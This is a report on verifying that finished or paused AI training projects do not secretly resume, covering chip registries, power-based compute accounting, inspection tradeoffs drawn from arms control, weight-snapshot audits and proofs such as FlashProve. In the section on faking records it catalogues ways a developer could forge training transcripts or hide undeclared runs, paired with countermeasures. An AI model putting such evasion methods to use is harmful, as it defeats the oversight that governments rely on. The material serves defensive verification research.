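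Power meters show how hard chips are working but reveal very little about what they are doing. They are mainly used for compute accounting. The verifier estimates from power readings how much work a cluster has done, subtracts the work the operator has declared and supported with evidence, and asks about the rest. Doing this well requires accurately estimating how much power each kind of job should draw, which Baker and colleagues consider an open research problem.

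The lower the limit on training runs, the more accurate the accounts must be. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the Memphis cluster could do about 2 × 10^26 operations in a month. An error of 1% would leave 2 × 10^24 operations unexplained, twice the size of the training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. That error would be acceptable in an agreement meant only to prevent runs on the scale of Astra.

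### Plan A

The most detailed plan built around chips is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It recommends a course of action, called Plan A, rather than predicting what will happen. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier work in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

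*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, sets out the rules for hardware. Chip factories and the companies that buy chips must register with their government and accept inspections, and the buyers need permission to resell their chips. Data centres must also register and show that they are very secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and allow someone to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time.

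Chips left over from past projects would be covered too. Governments would trace them through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, then move them to licensed data centres called whitesites, which the other country's auditors could inspect. A former training site would presumably have to become a whitesite or lose its chips. *Introducing Plan A*, by the same contributor, gives the project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

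The project also estimates that the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or roughly 0.25% of the world's some 200 million. At the speed assumed earlier, that cluster could repeat three months of training at Memphis in about five weeks. Plan A can tolerate it because the most advanced lawful AI projects would be far ahead. The same cluster would be disastrous under the much stricter limits of Scher and colleagues.

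*Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing during the pause even when both countries comply, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frontier that the pause holds fixed. Under the paper's test, each country must still have time to respond to a secret advance. A registry accurate enough when the pause began might therefore not be accurate enough five years later, even if nobody had hidden another chip.

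### The hardwired pause

Plan A would rely on monitoring to control old chips, which would still be able to train models. An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposes phasing those chips out. Under its "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Three of the researchers wrote in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

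Chips from past projects would stay in use at first, because replacements would take time to produce. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of these existing chips. Fithian told Nautilus that inspectors could also verify that owners had configured them to make training hard. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website lists settings that might do this, including limits on the speed of the chips and of the links between them. Slower links could restrict a former training cluster without anyone removing a chip, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody restored the faster links.

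Owners would retire the old chips once factories were making enough inference-only ones. This would come close to decommissioning in the nuclear sense, since the equipment essential to training would be gone. Inspectors would have little reason to return to a former site whose chips were all inference-only, except to check that no training-capable chips had arrived. The researchers would allow a few internationally governed "scientific preserves", where training-capable chips could be used for declared and transparent research.

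Retrofitting may be a quicker way to deal with the existing stock. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants engineers to develop kits that would limit existing hardware to inference, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. If the kits worked and owners could not easily reverse the conversion, an operator could convert a cluster in place when its project ended.

One kind of inference-only chip already exists on a small scale. *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip made by the Toronto start-up Taalas that has the weights of an 8-billion-weight Meta model built permanently into its silicon. Taalas claims the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has memory for adapters, small sets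 of extra weights that let its owner change how the model behaves. Chinese researchers, including some at the chip company Cambricon, proposed hardware of this general kind in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

Few companies want a chip tied to one model while developers keep releasing better models. Mint predicts that a pause would make such chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay current for years.

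### Old chips, foreign chips and broken safeguards

The most obvious gap in any registry is the millions of chips that manufacturers sold before it existed. Fithian replies that AI chips are expensive business equipment and leave long paper trails. A company that spends $10 million on computers will tell the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. These records work well for tracing chips bought by ordinary companies in a country with reliable record-keeping, but less well for smuggled chips or for a government that keeps the tax files and wants to hide its own purchases. Mint, which he co-wrote, accepts that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips.

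This objection is weaker for ended projects that the verifier already knows about. Inspectors could record the identity of every chip during a closing inspection, when the operator still has them all in one place. Undeclared clusters are harder, but visits to former sites would not find those either.

A registry of AI chips would also leave out ordinary computers, which people could in theory link together for training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for anyone to link in secret. The registry would miss more usable computing power if consumer devices became much more numerous or powerful.

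A second objection is that rival governments might not trust each other's chips. China might suspect that a security feature in an Nvidia chip was an American back door, and the United States would have similar doubts about attestations from a Huawei chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes security hardware with a fully open design that all parties could audit. It also proposes rules that the parties could change only through a jointly agreed procedure.

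*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that needs no chip both sides trust. Simple devices handle the critical tasks, such as computing and comparing hashes, while more powerful machines do the heavy computing separately. Each side can cross-check the results. This reduces the trust the two governments need, but Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they would still have to rely on each other's initial declarations of compute, on the inspectors and on whoever settles disputes.

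Security features can also fail. A flaw in one chip design may affect every chip of that type, and the owner has years to look for it. Chips from older projects are likely to have the weakest protection, and Baker and colleagues accept that insecure chips may need to be replaced. They mainly propose using several independent layers, so that a broken security feature would not also disable the taps and meters. They also urge caution about any verification tool that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Plan A's halt mechanism departs from that advice by letting either country stop the chips on its own.

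The equipment isn't ready either. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Both could be right if the one to two years start only once someone funds a serious effort. Even then, the devices would come too late to record hashes from projects that ended in 2026, so auditors would have none with which to challenge those projects' operators.

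## The case against repeated inspection

The oldest objection to inspection is that inspectors learn more than they came to check, and better equipment would not resolve it. Governments have refused arms agreements for this reason even when they could have accepted the limits. Inspectors who kept returning to a former AI site would keep learning what its owner does there now, and sceptics doubt that the reassurance justifies this disclosure. Many also doubt that the United States and China would ever agree to such visits.

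### How monitoring can sink an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must detect cheating well enough that the first state does better by complying. It must also reveal so little else that the second state does better by keeping the deal than by attacking or building up its own forces. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the first state can safely allow, there is no deal, even though both states would gain from one.

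In simplified notation, the condition for deterring secret cheating is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from arming successfully compared with the punishment for getting caught, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the cheater's expected gain minus the cost. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state needs closer monitoring when it could arm quickly or when new arms would greatly increase its power.

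By this standard, an ended AI project with its chips still in place needs very close monitoring, because it can restart quickly and a new frontier model could be worth a great deal to its owner. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns immediately when an attempt to arm succeeds. But a government could hide a secretly trained model and keep receiving the rewards of compliance, so the monitoring would have to be even closer.

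Of the cases Coe and Vaynman study, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the closest to an ended project. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The suspicion had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes were over, and Coe and Vaynman count this among the causes of the 2003 war. If an operator turned inspectors away from a former training site, it would be just as hard to tell whether it had restarted training or was protecting something else.

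The conflict between inspection and secrecy is not always so severe. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each superpower could monitor with its own intelligence, but that the two sides accepted inspections under the INF Treaty once they judged that the risk to their other secrets was mild. The risk of re-inspecting a former AI site therefore depends on how many other secrets the site holds.

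### Where AI falls between missiles and germs

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this alone does not prevent arms control. Arms control becomes harder, they argue, when outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart, because inspectors then need closer access. It becomes harder still when the technology is also part of ordinary industry, because close access then exposes many unrelated secrets.

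Mark Daley applied both lines of research to AI in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. He treats missile silos and biotechnology as two extremes. Silos are large, fixed and visible from above, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents inside a plant full of trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because of ordinary political disputes. A large AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but it can serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once.

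Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set size. He argues that its problems would make one another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data would reveal more violations but also more secrets. A state that withheld data to protect itself would leave the other side less certain, and opponents of the agreement at home would use that uncertainty to demand more access.

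A similar disagreement was one reason the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation.

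### What a series of visits could give away

Daley writes about current training, but his argument applies more strongly to a former training site that inspectors visit for years. Suppose a cluster of 200,000 chips, the size of xAI's in Memphis, has finished a training run and now serves customers. Inspectors come every three months to record serial numbers, power use and the number of chips on each job.

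The first visit shows inspectors the size and layout of the cluster. If 4,000 serial numbers have changed by the second visit, they can work out that the owner replaces about 2% of its chips each quarter, which suggests how reliable the hardware is and how many spares the owner must buy. After a year of power and job records, they could probably tell when the company tests new models and how long its experiments last. If one very large job replaced customer traffic during an international crisis, they would learn that the military can call on the site and how quickly. They would also know where the cables and backup generators are, which would help anyone planning sabotage or an air strike.

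Inspectors could not leave serial numbers and job records out of their notes, because they need the serial numbers to show that no chips have gone missing and the job records to show that nobody has resumed training. The risk of exposure would not decline as the old project's methods became dated, because each visit would expose the owner's current work.

The records might also become more revealing with age. Daley points out that a government must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future analysis systems as well as current ones. Ten years of quarterly visits would produce 40 sets of records, which a rival could combine with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. An agreement could require inspectors to delete old records, but the inspected country could not be sure that every copy was gone.

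The United States and China each have a reason to worry about inspections. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* recounts that in September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors. American companies would therefore hardly welcome inspectors from China. By one estimate, China has a seventh of America's computing power, and inspections would show Washington where the shortages are. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses.

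The objection to repeated inspection is weak at an emptied building, where inspectors have nothing left to learn. It is strongest at a converted site, where a restart would also be easiest to disguise.

### Hiding what inspectors do not need to see

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country undergoing a challenge inspection may limit what inspectors see, which is known as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of banned chemicals and their traces. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

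No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments have tried the rules for such inspections only in exercises. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

The IAEA has used managed access in real inspections, because its Additional Protocol lets countries protect commercial and security secrets. In 2015 it accepted an unusually restrictive arrangement at Parchin, an Iranian military complex where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them by camera. Analysis found two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, too few to settle the question. The agency said that Iran's building work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

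Managed access would work less well in a data centre, because logging off the computers would hide the evidence as well as the secrets. Random selection is more promising. Inspectors could choose a few racks of chips on arrival and check only what those were running, which would reveal much less than a full record of the site's work.

An information barrier restricts what a measuring device shows the inspector. In the version designed for nuclear warheads, a detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer in the device compares the result with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only a green or red light, because the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. The host must be sure the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged the light.

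American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian officials in 2000, and Britain and Norway later built one together for exercises. No treaty has yet relied on one to check warheads. INF inspectors used a simpler method at former SS-20 bases that had become bases for the SS-25, a permitted missile with one warhead instead of three. They told the two missiles apart by holding a neutron detector to the closed canister.

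For AI, the device might report only whether any job had exceeded the permitted amount of computing. The secure facility that Cankaya and colleagues describe for checking an operator's data follows the same principle but remains a proposal. Repeated use would weaken this protection, because inspectors could combine the yes-or-no answers. If they could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers about the same training run would be enough to narrow the range of its possible sizes to about a thousandth of the original, so the agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance.

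Daley wants to require this kind of separation across the whole system, a property he calls filterability. The monitoring must keep evidence of compliance apart from everything else, and the inspected country must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile government. Sending the verifier only hashes would partly achieve it, since a well-made hash does not reveal the data behind it. But the number and timing of the hashes would still show when the cluster was busy.

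### Whether the United States and China would agree

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators in 2026 and published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds vote. He also said that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today.

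The brothers do think the two presidents might strike an emergency deal after an AI disaster, such as a month-long blackout that killed two million people. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then, which is a reason to work on inspection methods now. The deal might not need to be a treaty, since Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses.

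China's record in talks gives the sceptics some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* attributes China's wariness of arms control partly to the fact that it has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after that crisis. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University told the Hindustan Times that concrete steps on AI might require "some accident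 or crisis".

Seth Center, who led the American delegation in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the country's leaders speak about them more openly. He still thinks Beijing may prefer to let the United States slow down while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

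The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, claims that China is eager for AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law, as Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles. That would be a good reason to reject an agreement without verification, but it is a weaker argument against inspections. Germany did much of its secret rearmament in the Soviet Union, beyond the reach of Allied inspectors, and expanded it after the inspectors left in 1927.

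The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* calls a deal to slow AI "unverifiable by its nature", because no inspectors could check companies in a large authoritarian country. Yet OPCW inspectors have made several hundred visits to China, many of them to working chemical plants, and the Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside its missile factory at Votkinsk. Such governments can therefore accept foreign inspectors at declared sites. These precedents are weaker evidence about hidden sites, and China has never opened an AI data centre to foreign arms inspectors.

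Some American analysts would rather not negotiate verification. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks and voluntary norms but advises officials against binding commitments and verifiable metrics. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical best practices to an arms control deal. Either approach would be easier to start than an inspection system and would protect more secrets, but neither would let one country check whether the other had resumed a training run.

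### Surveillance and concentrated power

Other critics fear surveillance by the inspectors. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several readers warned that its chip tracking would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules resemble those the United States applies to controlled medicines such as Xanax. Most people never notice those rules, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and prove that their stock is secure.

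The essay acknowledges that the medicine rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages. It says chip rules would probably be easier to enforce, because there are fewer factories and they belong to larger companies, and offers a guess that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Governments might also have to cap production of phones and personal computers, or require designs that cannot train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. The essay also acknowledges that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, would be a real loss of freedom.

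The comparison with other regulated industries works well for inspections of former training sites, since inspectors would visit industrial buildings that belong to large companies. Governments have licensed and inspected such businesses for decades without watching the general public. But giving a rival government a role in the licensing is untested. An American drug inspector answers to American courts, while Plan A would let the Chinese government halt chips in the United States.

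The Dossier also predicts that people who want to slow AI down would staff the international committee that sets its pace, and that the largest companies would end up with rules their smaller competitors cannot meet. A licensing system could easily have that effect, because a big company can spread the cost of compliance over more chips. A right to revisit listed sites a fixed number of times a year would carry less of this risk, because it would mainly affect companies that had already trained very large models and would give inspectors no say in who could train the next one.

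## Whether a finished training run can be checked from its records

Many of the objections to repeated inspection concern outsiders walking through a working data centre. A verifier could avoid such visits by auditing a finished training run from its records, in another building and months after the chips have been reassigned to other jobs. Researchers have designed such an audit in some detail and built prototypes of parts of it. It works only if the developer sets up the records before the run starts, and it covers only chips the verifier knows about.

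### From the chip's log to the training transcript

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model), Shavit (2023) proposed a complete design for such an audit. Unlike most work on verification, the design deals directly with runs that have ended. It is meant to let inspectors find out whether a chip owner carried out a forbidden run in the past few months.

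The records begin with snapshots of the weights on the chips. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the slice to the owner's storage, and saves a hash of it on the chip in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a snapshot. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average.

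A slice identifies the run that produced it, because it contains millions or billions of numbers and two different runs have practically no chance of producing the same slice. Its values follow almost entirely from the training data, the order of the data, the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.

The developer stores the training transcript and at first gives the verifier only hashes of it. The verifier picks chips at random from a registry of chip owners, confirms their serial numbers, reads the hashes stored on them and looks for signs of tampering. The owner can remove the storage drives and ship the chips to a neutral place for these checks, so inspectors don't need to enter the data centre.

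How many chips they must examine depends on the share q of the owner's chips that hold evidence of the run. If the verifier examines s chips, the chance of missing the evidence every time is (1 − q)^s. When q is 1%, examining 230 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot, however many chips the owner has. Shavit's full formula is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tm / T), with q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTm))

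Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. Each chip takes f snapshots a day, and Tm is the number of days between rounds of inspection. The first part of q is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs, and the second is the chance that a given chip took a snapshot in that time.

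Larger runs are much easier to catch. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end requires 771 chip inspections a year. Detecting a run 13 times larger requires 60 a year. This 90% chance applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot from the first half of such a run would look like lawful work.

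Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times as much computing power, so the same formula would require roughly 1,500 inspectors. About 26 would be enough to catch a run as large as three months on the whole Memphis cluster.

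For each hash found on a sampled chip, the developer has to provide the portion of the weights that was hashed and the transcript of the training that produced it. If the transcript is authentic, the verifier can use it to determine how much compute the run used, what data it used, how much of it was reinforcement learning, and how well the resulting model performs on agreed tests.

The developer must also keep transcripts of small runs, because the verifier cannot tell from a slice of weights how large a run it came from. Without a transcript, the verifier cannot distinguish a permitted experiment from a forbidden project. Shavit also had no reliable way to separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He proposed exempting some chips for the time being, so the audit could clear only the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored.

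### How a developer could fake the record

Repeating the whole run would show whether a transcript was authentic, but it would take as much computation as the original. Jia and colleagues had already suggested a test that needs less computation in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A developer who trained a model has the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, while a thief has only the final weights. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. It does not have to match exactly, because the same computation on the same hardware can give slightly different results.

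Other researchers soon found ways to pass this test with false records. One way to cheat is to join stretches of two real runs and present them as one, so that only the joint is false. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 of them, it has a 5% chance of catching a single false joint.

An arms control audit is harder still. Unlike the thief, the developer knows the model's true history, and a government might spend more on forging the transcript than it spent on the run. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem. He thought the verifier had one advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript before learning what tests it will face. The IAEA likewise keeps some of its detection methods secret.

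*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. In the first, the developer commits to a random seed in advance, and the starting weights and the order of the data must both follow from it. This defeats any forgery that relies on carefully chosen starting weights or data order. The second check works because a model briefly memorizes the data it was just trained on better than other data. If the transcript lists a document shortly before a checkpoint and the checkpoint shows no sign of that memorization, the transcript is probably false. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

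Checks based on training records suit pre-training better than reinforcement learning, where the data come from the model's own attempts and nobody can fix their order at the start. This matters because OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were largely in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated its data instead, but this method is untested.

### Repeating part of a run today

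Baker and colleagues treat these tests as one case of partial re-execution, which can also cover the use of a finished model and some non-AI work, such as physics simulations. This could help at a converted site, where the operator's account of the new workload needs checking. Baker and colleagues also collected known and possible forgeries and matched them with checks.

| How to fake the record | Possible check |
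|---|---|
| Join stretches of different runs | Test every segment cheaply, for example for sudden jumps in the weights |
| Choose the starting weights or data order to fit a false account | Require both to follow from a seed fixed in advance |
| List the wrong training data | Test whether each checkpoint remembers the data listed just before it |
| Submit code that loads finished weights instead of computing them | Split the code into standard parts and recalculate some results with independent code |
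| Declare the same work twice, or pad it with useless steps | Look for duplicates and for calculations whose results the code never uses |

Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and someone may still invent a forgery that passes all of them. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as an unsolved problem how to get strong guarantees from partial re-execution when results vary and the developer is trying to cheat.

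The variation comes mostly from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and chips do not always add in the same order. The difference grows as training continues, and also if the verifier uses another type of chip, which may calculate exponentials and square roots slightly differently. Developers can avoid much of this variation by using hardware and software that give repeatable results. Google trained the first Gemini model on equipment that gave identical results every time, according to Baker and colleagues. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines also use repeatable software for production training. DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown, and Thinking Machines reports one of 5%.

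Whoever then runs the test must not be able to steal the model. The usual solution is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured and disconnected from the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and searches them for storage devices as they leave. Only an agreed amount of information gets out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also considers a data centre that both sides trust.

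The verifier needs chips similar enough to the developer's to repeat the work, and these could contain a back door if they come from the developer's country. The verifier could have the code rewritten for its own chips as a cross-check. Simulating the suspect chips in software would be about 10,000 times slower.

The size of the trusted cluster limits how much it can check. A cluster of 1,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier for Memphis, would need more than two years to repeat 5% of a three-month run there. It could repeat a thousandth of the run in 17 days. If the run has 1,000 checkpoints, that is a single segment, but if it has 100,000, it is 100 segments from all parts of the run. More frequent checkpoints make the audit stronger for the same amount of computing, but the developer has to store more data.

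Storing checkpoints costs little compared with the chips in a cluster the size of the one in Memphis, which cost billions of dollars. A thousand checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights take up about 2,000 terabytes, or $90,000 worth of drives at the price Baker and colleagues use. Repeating the run exactly also requires the internal state of the training program, which would multiply the total several times.

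Recent prototypes and designs mostly concern the use of models, which is easier to repeat than training because each answer is a short, separate calculation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have operators commit to their records in advance and evaluate a random sample in disconnected rooms. It keeps cryptographic proofs as a fallback in case they mature. The design could in principle identify every pass of data through a model, but only with network taps in place.

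### Keeping the sensitive data

A transcript can contain medical records, state secrets or customers' conversations, and storing it creates a risk of theft even if the verifier never sees it. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no data. Baker and colleagues propose exempting people with small amounts of data, letting large customers store their own, or keeping the data encrypted in the customer's country. The verifier could also choose a random sample by hash, without seeing the contents, and the developer would store only that sample.

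They also suggest deleting usage data after a few days if no discrepancy has come up. That is sensible for live monitoring but would prevent a re-audit a year later. A rule for ended projects would have to treat training records differently from customers' conversations. Developers already have practical reasons to keep training data, such as reusing it in later runs.

Storing records for a long time also helps the verifier because, as Baker and colleagues point out, methods for detecting malicious code and data will probably improve. A developer who could fool today's tests would still have to worry about those used five years from now. As long as the records exist, a re-audit could expose a forged transcript.

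### FlashProve proves use, not training

A cryptographic proof could let anyone check a training run without repeating any of it. The developer's computer would produce a file showing that the calculations were done correctly, and the checker would only need to verify that file. In a zero-knowledge proof, the file also reveals nothing about the secret inputs, such as the weights.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for a large language model. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to an answer showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

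| Step | Cost on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, enough for some 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (pieces of text) per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing | 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

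A verifier can check the proofs on an ordinary computer, but a provider that proved one request in a hundred would nearly double its GPU time. This is still much faster than an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long conversation contains, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. It also needs a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 stored answers from ordinary software with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every token. A provider would therefore have to serve customers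 the whole-number version for the proof to fit the answers they receive. Anthropic has released the code as a research artifact that it does not maintain.

*Sable* (2026) describes another system, which handles 4,096 tokens. Each proof is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to expose a secret model. The system is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public.

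Neither system proves anything about training. A company that had paused a project could publish a fingerprint of its last checkpoint and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights. It could not use FlashProve to show how it had trained the weights, how much compute it had used, or that it had not trained a copy further since. A proof for one answer also does not show what else the same chips were used for.

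Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that two research groups discussed proving how much computation a training run had used. With a working proof of that kind, a government could confirm that a completed run stayed below a computation limit without seeing any of the model's data, but the proof would cover only that declared run, not any undeclared ones.

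### Work that nobody declared

A developer could hand over an authentic transcript of every run except the forbidden one. Compute accounting can reveal the missing work. In the simplest version set out by Baker and colleagues, the verifier converts declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. The verifier compares the result with the number of hours the chips were active.

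Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and all of them were active for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and customer traffic of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and partial re-execution confirms both. At 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the size of the run that Scher and colleagues would ban.

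The operator may have an innocent explanation, because everything depends on the assumed utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | What the chips could have done | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 13.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation of about 50% is common in training, but it ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the work and the equipment. If a verifier assumes a low figure, a skilled cheat can hide undeclared work, but if it assumes a high one, it will accuse honest operators whose software is inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators reach the assumed level. The verifier could also check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)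 draws on measurements from an H200 chip, including some of training hidden in work declared as serving customers.

Accounting and partial re-execution depend on each other. Without re-execution, an operator could explain unaccounted-for computing by inventing harmless work. Accounting is needed because even a genuine transcript doesn't show what the rest of the cluster was doing. Accounting also makes forgery harder, because the computing needed to fabricate a convincing transcript would show up as unexplained work.

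Inspectors can make the comparison long after a project ends, provided somebody has kept the readings that show when the chips were active. As in the earlier Memphis example, a small hidden run could fit within the margin of error. So could further training of a finished model, which needs much less compute than the original training.

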